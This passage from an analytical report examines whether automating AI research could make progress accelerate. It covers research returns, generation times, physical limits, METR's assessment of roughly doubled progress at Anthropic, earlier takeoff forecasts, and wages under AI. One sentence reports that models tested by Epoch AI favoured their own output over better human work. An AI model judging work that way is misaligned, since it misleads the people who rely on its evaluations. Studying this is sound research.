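Ho and Whitfill themselves describe exponents above 1 as unrealistic. They had only an average rate of progress for each subfield, which is too little to estimate λ and β separately, but they hoped it was enough to estimate their ratio. That hope is reasonable, because faster progress for the same effort implies a higher ratio whatever the two exponents are.

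But the ratio r determines only whether progress accelerates. How quickly it accelerates depends on the difference, λ − β, so a forecaster who knew r exactly still couldn't work out a date. If the ratio is 1.39, as in the example, and λ is 1, then β is 0.72 and a tenfold speed-up takes 23 months. With the same ratio and a λ of 0.5, β is 0.36 and the speed-up takes 44 months.

### What may have pushed the estimates up or down

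The most serious reason to think the estimates are too high is that the historical data come from years when compute was growing rapidly. The data may therefore overstate what the same researchers could have done with a fixed stock of chips.

Ho and Whitfill calculate how large the correction could be. If labour and compute have an elasticity of substitution of 1, and compute makes up two thirds of research effort, a software loop increases only the remaining third, which is labour. r must then be multiplied by one third, which lowers the central estimates from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. Progress would accelerate only if the uncorrected r were above 3, which is near the top of the interval for language models and above the other two intervals.

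However, this correction assumes that the number of useful experiments stays fixed. Davidson replied to the compute objection that better software lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. If the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as software improves, both inputs double when A doubles, and no correction is needed. If experiments have to grow with the largest models, the bottleneck remains. Whitfill and Wu's two conflicting results don't settle which is true. This disagreement changes r by a factor of three, so it matters more than most of the others.

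There are also reasons to think that the estimates are too low:

- Most of them leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as further training for particular skills or better tools for using the model.
- OpenAI's researchers also use ideas from universities, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Counting academic research would lower the growth of effort and raise r.
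- Better models may do research that no number of weaker ones could, so the effective workforce may grow faster than A.

Paper counts could give too low or too high a figure for the research behind language models. Today's models use residual connections, for instance, which came largely from work on computer vision, so a count of language papers leaves that research out. Adding all computer vision papers would include a great deal of unrelated work.

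It is also unclear how well efficiency measures intelligence. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. Ord calls what the equation describes a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems doing research could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

### Generation time

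The equation treats improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately produced more researchers. On that assumption, the doublings in the 17-month example get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into 19 months. The curve approaches a vertical line, called a vertical asymptote.

Real feedback happens in rounds, because somebody has to develop a better model before it can do any research. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time, and proves that a vertical asymptote requires two things:

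1. The generation times have to shrink so quickly that all of them together, T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + …, add up to a finite total.
2. Capability has to keep growing beyond every limit.

If a round never takes less than, say, a week, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability on that date is still finite, however large the gains become.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985 in which the generation times do shrink fast enough. Computing speeds had been doubling about every two years. Suppose AI takes over the research behind this trend and runs on the computers it improves. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then think twice as fast and need one year for the next, then half a year, and so on:

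2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

The model predicts infinitely fast computers after four years. It assumes that ideas never get harder to find, but Ord notes that in practice each doubling has required more researchers and more money. New chips also take time to manufacture, no matter how fast their designers think.

To produce an asymptote, generation times must shrink fast enough for their total to stay finite. If each round takes half as long as the last (12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on), the total approaches two years, and a gain of one point per round would be enough to produce an asymptote. If the nth round takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the rounds still get as short as anyone likes, but their total grows without limit, so no gain per round, however large, would produce one.

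Growth can still be faster than exponential when the generation time is fixed. Suppose each round takes three months and adds the square of the current level. Starting from 1, the level goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442, all within 15 months. This sequence eventually outgrows any exponential curve. It never reaches a vertical asymptote, where the level would become infinite in a finite time, but anyone affected by the technology would hardly notice the difference.

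The delay matters more for when progress accelerates. If we keep the λ and β of the 17-month example but the workforce benefits from better software only once every three months, software takes about 27 months to become 512 times as good, instead of 17. Progress still accelerates in this example, with the next two three-month rounds multiplying software quality by about five and nine.

### How short training runs could become

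At ten times today's pace, software would improve about a hundredfold during a three-month training run. To sustain that pace, developers would have to make each new model about a hundred times as good as the last by this measure, or find a way to complete each cycle of improvement faster.

Better software can shorten training. If it cuts the compute needed to reach a given ability to an eighth, a three-month run takes about 11 days on the same chips, but it produces a model of the same ability. A developer that wants a more capable model has to use some of the savings for more training, which makes the run longer again. Splitting the savings between speed and ability could still cut the time between generations to weeks, though each generation would then improve less on the last.

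AI researchers could avoid a long training run by training an existing model further on selected tasks or improving its scaffold, the surrounding program that gives it instructions and tools. Ord estimates that a round of scaffold design could take seconds, while developing better methods for the first stage of training takes months and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. But the fastest of these loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. An agent that keeps redesigning its scaffold will probably soon run out of useful changes unless its model also improves.

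Ord therefore thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Growth would be faster than exponential only while generation times were getting shorter. If they reach a minimum and each generation still multiplies capability by the same factor, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. For example, if the minimum were one month and each generation doubled capability, software would become about 4,000 times as good in a year, compared with roughly six times at the current pace.

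This makes generation time worth measuring, and Ord suggests that governments could require leading companies to report it. Measuring returns alone can't establish whether an asymptote is coming, because the conditions in Ord's theorem depend on the whole future course of the loop. A few years of data can only provide evidence for or against an asymptote.

### Physical limits to the loop

No physical process can follow these curves forever. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits, but nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

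Davidson and Houlden estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* that software could become a million to ten quadrillion (10^16) times as efficient before it reaches its effective limits. That allows 20 to 53 doublings, and the tenfold speed-up in Chan and colleagues' example needs only nine. On these figures, an explosion would be well under way long before limits ended it. But the estimates deserve little confidence. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one of the two called them "especially speculative" and said they came mainly from asking people to guess how far software could improve beyond the efficiency of the brain.

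Progress might also stop much earlier. Ord lists several ceilings below the limits of intelligence. Neural networks may be much less efficient than the best possible algorithms, and silicon chips may be far from the best possible hardware. AI researchers may lack training data for skills that people rarely write down. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn new facts about the world, and could not predict a chaotic system very far ahead. An AI at one of the lower ceilings could still be far more capable than people, so the height of the ceiling matters a great deal for predicting what comes after an explosion.

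Some measures of capability can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. For example, the average time a system works before making a mistake becomes infinite once the system stops making mistakes on the tasks in the test. Another system might still solve much harder problems, or solve the same ones with far less compute.

### Loops that run through chips and money

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed number of chips. But AI could also design better chips, help to manufacture more of them, and earn the money to pay for them. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates the chance that each feedback loop could keep progress accelerating by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These are qualitative judgements, but the order makes sense because duplicating a factory adds more than duplicating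 a research team. However, the loops most likely to sustain an acceleration are also the slowest, because factories take years to build.

Feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate progress on their own can be strong enough together. Cunningham and colleagues describe three: AI improves its own software, AI raises output that pays for more training compute and data, and AI raises output that pays for more research compute. They derive a strength for each loop, and progress accelerates if the three strengths add up to more than 1. With hypothetical strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the software loop alone would not sustain acceleration, but the total of 1.1 would. "Output" can mean the revenue of a single AI company, so the loops that depend on it can operate before the whole economy grows.

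*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models such connections across the economy. Better technology in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, if software research is fully automated and other sectors are 5% automated, growth heads towards infinity within six years. Bottlenecks do not change this result if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, growth becomes explosive when each dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

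The simulation is useful for showing that an explosion could still happen if r is below 1 for software alone, but its six-year figure is much less useful as a forecast. That figure depends on rapid automation, which is disputed, and Ord's objection applies especially strongly to loops that pass through factories and construction sites. Trammell's limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once could cause further delay.

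### Acceleration before full automation

Feedback can begin while people still do part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI keeps speeding up its own progress without more staff or compute from outside. Leaving economic loops aside, this requires

(return to research) × (effect of AI capability on research effort) × (effect of better software on AI capability) > 1,

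where each factor is the percentage change in one quantity that a 1% change in another produces.

To estimate roughly where things stood in 2026, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score across many benchmarks. Acceleration would become self-sustaining if each additional point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from the gains AI engineers have reported that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared.

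A figure of 9% means the feedback loop has about 60% of the strength required to sustain itself. Each 1% of progress would lead to another 0.6%, then another 0.36%, and so on, for a total of 2.5%. As long as companies keep adding people and chips, a loop of this strength could eventually make progress two and a half times as fast as it would be without feedback.

Crossing the threshold would not guarantee a long acceleration either, because AI is likely to improve some parts of the software much faster than others. For example, if two processes each use half of a model's compute, Amdahl's law means that improving only one of them can at most double overall efficiency. Some components also have little room for improvement. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" to begin where AI can easily check its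 results, such as in making models cheaper to run, and to stall unless AI also learns to improve parts that are harder to test.

An acceleration could also be narrow. AI might get much better at optimising algorithms, which is enough to keep the feedback loop going, without getting much better at other work that people would pay for. AI research would then speed up far more than the rest of the economy.

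Two members of the team, writing for METR, describe their estimates as "very loose" and a first draft. The gap between 9% and 15% is small compared with the uncertainty in either number, so the calculation is weak evidence that progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration in 2026. They also find evidence that the gain per point has been increasing, so there is little reason to expect the same answer a year or two later.

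## Comparing the argument with measured acceleration and earlier forecasts

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the feedback loop from engineers' reports of their own productivity. The four most common measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research are, from least to most informative, the share of code that AI writes, the amount of code a company produces, researchers' estimates of their own speed, and the growth of benchmark scores.

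### Code, self-reports and benchmark scores

The share of code that AI writes is almost useless as a guide to speed. A programmer who used to write 100 lines a day might now write 10 and leave the other 90 to AI, or still write 100 and have AI add 900. AI's share is 90% in both cases, but output is unchanged in the first and ten times as high in the second. The share also can't go above 100%, so once AI writes nearly everything, it can barely rise even if output keeps growing.

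The amount of code is a better measure, but it needs a lot of interpretation. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much faster this made them at research. Suppose they used to spend half their time coding, and AI doesn't help with the other half. If code and other work can replace each other with an elasticity of 1, the speed-up is

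8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

The overall speed-up hardly depends on the elasticity: it is between 2.75 and 2.91 whether the elasticity is 0.5 or 2. At 0.5, researchers move their time to work that coding can't replace and spend only 17% of it on code, so they must code 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. At 2, they spend 83% of their time on code and need to code only 4.8 times as fast for the same output.

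A line of code may be worth less than it used to be, which would lower the estimated speed-up. In an early METR experiment, developers using AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. If AI also helps more with low-stakes code than with important code, the speed-up falls to about 2. Some of the new code may be barely useful, such as a project visualisation tool that nobody would have built by hand. Kwa's central estimate is a speed-up of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

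Faster researchers still need compute for their experiments. Kwa cites AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that research speed is roughly (researchers' speed)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45. With compute unchanged, researchers who are 2.8 times as fast make research 1.8 times as fast, and they would need to be 3.5 times as fast to double its speed. An eightfold increase in code may therefore be consistent with research that is less than twice as fast.

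Researchers' own estimates at least cover the whole job, but people are bad at making them. In METR's experiment in early 2025, experienced open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR began a larger experiment that August, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the results were unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they would have had to do some tasks without AI, and their absence probably made the measured benefit too small. Some who did take part ran several agents at once, so it was hard to tell how long each task had taken.

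Anthropic's surveys of its staff also have problems. METR (2026) reviewed one that the company had used as evidence that its models could not yet automate research. METR criticised the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

Benchmark scores are the closest measure of what AI research produces, but they don't show why progress sped up. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability that seems to have begun in 2024 with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new technique can therefore speed up progress even if AI did none of the research. Epoch AI also warned that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check. Benchmarks also become worse at distinguishing between models as scores approach perfect. Kinniment, Shetty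 and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Revenue is a fifth possible measure, since customers pay for useful work, but the combined revenue of several companies can accelerate even when each grows at a constant rate. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the total speeds up as the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of it. If one company starts with revenue of 90 and grows 3.5-fold every year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold, their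 combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used far better data than outsiders usually get. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time employees working at the company between August 12 and October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

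METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence for this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Estimate | Growth since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
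| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

If the index used to rise by 10 points a year, a rate of 1.9 means it rose by 19 points in the past year. Each point stands for a multiplication of effective compute, the combined effect of more training compute and better software, so doubling the pace would turn tenfold yearly growth into hundredfold growth.

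The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 leaves out much of the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. Changing an assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed widens the range to between 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, and 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

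The figure of 1.4 for all developers is harder to dismiss. METR offers two explanations: the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the measured acceleration is an error. Anthropic also progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, so any return to its normal pace would look like a speed-up.

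Unreleased models are evidence for a lasting change in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that public models alone could suggest a single jump, with the release of Claude Mythos, and otherwise the old rate of progress. The newer internal models don't fit that pattern. METR dated each of them by the day most employees could use it, but it worked from records and didn't test the models itself.

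### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed a lot in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

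If the pace of progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the original. AI then made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, so the figure of 2 somewhat overstates its contribution. If the acceleration was only 1.4-fold, the same calculation gives 1.3.

Most of that help went to human researchers. One told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, but researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it might soon. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

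Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said this was to protect information that could speed up other developers. The redactions include measures of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check METR's reasons for attributing 80% to AI or for expecting few obstacles. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities.

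METR disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. It also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. The team was not unanimous about the doubling. The assessment is still worth considering, because METR had seen the hidden evidence and most of the team found it convincing, but "about twice" is better treated as an informed judgement than as a measurement.

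### From doubled progress to researchers ten times as fast

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the hidden evidence. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) draws a much larger number from the assessment, arguing that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it may be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast. Her argument depends on four assumptions.

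The first is that all of the extra progress came from software. Capabilities improve through better software and more training compute, and METR found that training compute had not grown faster than before. Software progress must therefore have more than doubled its pace to double the total. If software used to supply half of all progress, it now has to improve three times as fast, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If it used to supply two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between two and three times, to allow for doubt about the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

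Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally to software research, with an elasticity of substitution of 1, so research speed is the square root of the product of labour and compute. The third assumption is that experiment compute has stayed on its old trend. The speed-up in labour must then be the square of the speed-up in research, so a two- to threefold speed-up in research implies a four- to ninefold speed-up in labour.

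The result is very sensitive to how labour and compute combine. The table applies the elasticity formula to several values researchers have proposed.

| Elasticity and weight on labour | Labour speed-up needed to double software research | To triple it |
|---|---|---|
| 2, one half | 3.3 | 6.1 |
| 1, 0.55 (Greenblatt) | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| 1, one half (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
| 0.83, one half | 4.5 | 12 |
| 0.67, one half | 5.8 | 42 |
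| 1, one third | 8 | 27 |
| 0.5, one half | Impossible | Impossible |

In the last row, where the elasticity is 0.5 with equal weights, no amount of labour can make research twice as fast. If METR is right about both the doubling and AI's share of it, compute can't be that tight a bottleneck.

Experiment compute may be the weakest point, because METR's published finding is about training compute, and a company can increase one without the other. If Anthropic had twice as much compute for experiments as its old trend implied, researchers would need to be only 2 to 4.5 times as fast, instead of 4 to 9.

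The fourth assumption is that ideas have become harder to find because researchers have been using them up faster. AI then has to help more and more just to sustain the new pace of progress, so the speed-up needed now is larger than it was at the start. For this reason, Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold, but says that substantially more or less is plausible.

This last adjustment could be much larger. Suppose software quality used to double every 4.5 months and has improved at twice that rate for six months. Software is now about 2.5 times as good as it would have been on the old trend. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. To keep software improving at double the old rate, labour has to be ten times as fast if β is 0.5, and 25 times as fast if β is 1, which is close to Chan and colleagues' value.

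Cotra notes that the figure of ten agrees surprisingly well with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their speed-up at about twelve. According to Brinsa, the twelve came from Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence, so the agreement means little. Only a few months earlier, Kwa had estimated a speed-up of about 2.5 from code, although that estimate left out any help with other work and the models have improved since.

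Making researchers ten times faster has a different effect from hiring ten times as many. Cotra compares the tenfold speedup to a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people. On this reading, AI already provides something like serial speed, even though most of the work still goes through humans.

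Cotra adds in the subtitle that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. That would require the feedback loop to be strong enough to sustain itself. The forecast could fail on the fourth assumption, because if AI's help to researchers stops growing, progress slows down again instead of staying at twice the old rate.

### The companies' own figures

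Anthropic's own figures for 2026 look contradictory until one asks what each of them measures.

| Month | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| March | 4 times | Median staff estimate of their own output |
| April | "Well short" of 2 times | AI's effect on the overall pace of progress |
| June | 8 times | Code merged per contributor |
| August | Less than 2 times | AI's effect on research, in the public risk report |
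| September | At least 1.5 times | Speed-up given with the release of Claude Opus 5.5 |
| October | About 12 times | Average in informal staff polls |

The large numbers measure individual people or the amount of code, while the small ones measure the progress of the whole company, so the eight and the twelve can't be compared directly with METR's two. Kwa's calculation shows how an eightfold increase in code can yield less than a twofold increase in research.

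The August figure was less certain than the public report suggested. Anthropic said publicly that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press story (Chan and Huamani, 2026), quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

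The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. As Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

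In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on November 10 it said in an amended securities filing that it had. The company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, and Anthropic and METR were looking at much of the same data, so it is not a second measurement that confirms METR's.

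There is less evidence about OpenAI. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, estimates that AI had made research engineering about 1.6 times as fast at both companies, up from about 1.4 times at the start of the year. These are one outsider's estimates of engineering speed, so they can't show whether OpenAI's models later improved twice as fast as before. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is a reason not to assume Anthropic's rate applies across the industry.

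### Well-specified tasks and research judgement

METR's assessment covers tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program or a language model can grade. Much of research doesn't fit that description, including deciding which question is worth asking, noticing that a result looks wrong, and picking out the finding that matters. In April, Anthropic described its acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment".

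At Epoch AI, Kelly Hong tested six models on the group's own work instead of benchmark questions. None met the staff standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, which casts doubt on any plan to have AI choose among millions of AI-written results.

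OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against the staff standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, yet the two models score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's main evidence is a version of that index, so the same rise in the index may correspond to quite different gains in real work.

The test doesn't contradict METR's finding. A model can fall short of a good employee on every task and still make good employees much faster, as a research assistant does. Epoch AI is also a small organisation with its own kind of work, and one round of tests can't show how quickly models are improving. The results do count against treating current models as drop-in researchers, as the estimates of millions of AI workers do. Cotra's tenfold speed-up, if real, comes from people using AI, so it can't be multiplied by the number of copies that would fit on Anthropic's chips.

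How fast judgement improves therefore matters more than how fast the index rises. If people still have to choose and interpret the experiments, and this takes up 10% of a project, Amdahl's law limits researchers to ten times their old speed, which Cotra's estimate already reaches. A larger speedup would require AI to help with judgement too, or judgement to have originally taken up less of the work.

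### How earlier forecasts have fared

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made one of the best-known forecasts of a gradual takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He expected "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. To double in four years, world output would have to grow by about 19% a year. It has recently grown by about 3% a year, a rate at which doubling takes more than two decades. Even this "slow" takeoff would therefore be far faster than anything in economic history. Neither interval has begun, so the forecast remains untested.

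The reasoning behind the forecast can be tested sooner. Christiano argued that before anyone builds an AI that transforms research, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is very useful, so the effects will arrive in stages. Events at Anthropic fit this argument well. AI sped up research there while it still couldn't do the most important parts alone, and the company's figures rose over several quarters.

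A smaller test went against Christiano. In an exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expected more sudden jumps, he gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025. Because the result was at least twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view, someone who had thought the two views equally plausible should then have favoured his by about two to one. That is a modest change, and progress in mathematics can be fast without coming in sudden jumps.

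*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is much easier to score because it describes a fictional leading company, OpenBrain, almost month by month. It gives the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress as a multiple of what it would be without AI.

| Date in the scenario | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 times |
| End of 2026 | 2 times |
| January 2027 | 3 times |
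| March 2027 | 4 times |
| September 2027 | 50 times |

METR's figure covers all progress, including the part due to training compute, so it has to be converted before it can be compared with these. If software used to supply half of progress, a doubling overall means that software progress became three times as fast. If a fifth of that acceleration had other causes, software progress would have been 1.4 times as fast without AI. AI would then have multiplied software progress by 3 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.1, almost exactly the scenario's level for the end of 2026. The same calculation with METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers gives about 1.6, close to the scenario's level for early 2026.

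Mowshowitz judges Anthropic to be several months ahead of the scenario. This is possible, since METR's estimate is for October, but the uncertainty is too large to tell whether the company is slightly ahead, on schedule or somewhat behind. The scenario did well at predicting a moderate speed-up by late 2026. Its boldest claim, the jump from 4 to 50 within six months in 2027, is still in the future and may be wrong even if the earlier prediction was right.

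In December 2025 the forecasters published a revised model with later dates for the full automation of coding, largely because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Cotra thinks that a naive reading of METR's report implies much shorter timelines than this team and most other outside researchers have projected. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. If METR's central estimate holds up, the original scenario predicted this speedup more accurately than the later revisions did.

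The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology*, also published in April 2025, predicting that AI's transformative effects on the economy and society would be "slow (on the timescale of decades)". They argued that new methods must first become useful products, and organisations must then change how they work before they benefit. A year and a half is too short to test a forecast about decades. METR's assessment concerns the first stage, at a company with strong reasons to adopt its own products quickly, so it is weak evidence about adoption in hospitals or law firms.

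It is a bigger problem for anyone who takes their view to mean that AI research itself must continue at its usual pace. An AI company can test software on its own computers without waiting for customers or regulators, and Anthropic seems to have done so to considerable effect. If the resulting systems become good enough to do whole jobs, they may not spread as slowly as earlier technologies did.

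The two camps had already narrowed their differences in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (November 2025). They agreed that most existing benchmarks would probably be saturated soon, that AI might still fail at mundane tasks, and that AI that could do nearly everything people do would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future. A year later, high scores on the index and poor results on Epoch AI's everyday work match what both camps said to expect, so they don't favor either view. Results on the same kind of work in 2027 could show which view is right, because in the *AI 2027* scenario AI surpasses the best human researchers by September of that year.

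## Judging whether less capable agents would be priced out or selected out

Faster AI research produces more capable AI, but this displaces people and older systems only if it takes away their work, income or influence. One argument is that they will be priced out, because AI may do the same work so cheaply that nobody can live on what it pays. Another is that they will be selected out, because whatever grows fastest eventually makes up nearly all of an economy, and AI and the organisations that rely on it may grow faster than the rest. Neither argument requires a single system to beat all the others.

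The price argument needs four premises:

1. AI can do the whole of a job as well as a person, without anyone's help.
2. Buyers don't care whether a person or a machine does it.
3. Companies can keep adding AI workers until the work costs little more than the computing it uses.
4. That cost is less than a person needs to live on.

If all four hold for one job, people have to find another. If they hold for every job, nobody can live on wages.

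### Comparative advantage with two tasks

People can still have work even if AI is better than them at everything. In Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith explains this with comparative advantage, the idea that total output is highest when each worker does what they are best at relative to their other options. In his example, one unit of compute can provide medical care worth $1,000 or engineering worth $2,000, while an hour of a doctor's care is worth $200. To complete the example, this report assumes the doctor could instead do an hour of engineering worth $100.

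| | Medicine | Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| AI, using one unit of compute | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Person, working one hour | $200 | $100 |

AI is better than the person at both medicine and engineering. Together they produce $2,200 if the AI does the engineering and the person does the medicine, but only $1,100 the other way round. The person keeps the medical work because using the AI's compute for it would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering.

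How much a doctor can earn alongside AI depends on how scarce compute is. As companies build more chips, they use them for engineering first, and each extra piece of engineering is worth less than the last. Once another unit of compute adds less than $1,000 there, it goes into medicine, and the doctor has to compete with AI directly. A unit of compute provides five times as much care as an hour of the doctor's time, so the doctor can charge at most a fifth of the unit's price for an hour. That is $200 if the unit costs $1,000, but 20 cents if it costs $1.

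Smith says only that high wages are possible, and that they depend on some limit that applies to AI but not to people. He also correctly argues that compute will always have other uses, so the cost of using it for medicine can't fall to zero. But a wage low enough to compete with that cost may still be far too low to live on. As *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* points out, no law of economics guarantees as many jobs as people want, or pay above any particular level.

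### The ceiling on wages

The same reasoning gives a ceiling for any job that AI can do alone:

highest hourly wage = price of the compute ÷ hours of human work it does.

If a dollar of computing does ten hours of a person's work, an employer can get an hour of that work done for 10 cents, so the person's wage for it can't stay above 10 cents an hour. This is true whether the job used to pay $15 an hour or $150.

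The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, derives this ceiling for a whole economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can do all economically valuable work given enough compute. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as live performance, which doesn't have to. Because the number of people is limited, bottleneck work can keep expanding only if AI does some of every kind of it.

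Comparative advantage doesn't require people and AI to specialise in different work. When two countries trade two goods and one country is much larger, the smaller one can't supply all that the larger one needs of either good. The larger country therefore makes both, and its costs set their relative prices. In Restrepo's model, AI corresponds to the larger country.

The price of compute no longer caps what people can earn if AI needs their help. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) models firms that compare a person's wage with the cost of compute plus human review. Suppose a person earning $40 an hour can do a task in an hour, and AI can do it with $1 of compute and 15 minutes of human review at the same wage. AI costs $11, so the firm uses it, but each task still takes 15 minutes of human work. If the lower price led customers to buy more than four times as much, the work would take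 more human hours than before.

### Whether real wages would fall

A wage of 10 cents an hour might be enough to live on if machines made everything people need for almost nothing. Economists disagree about whether production would become that cheap.

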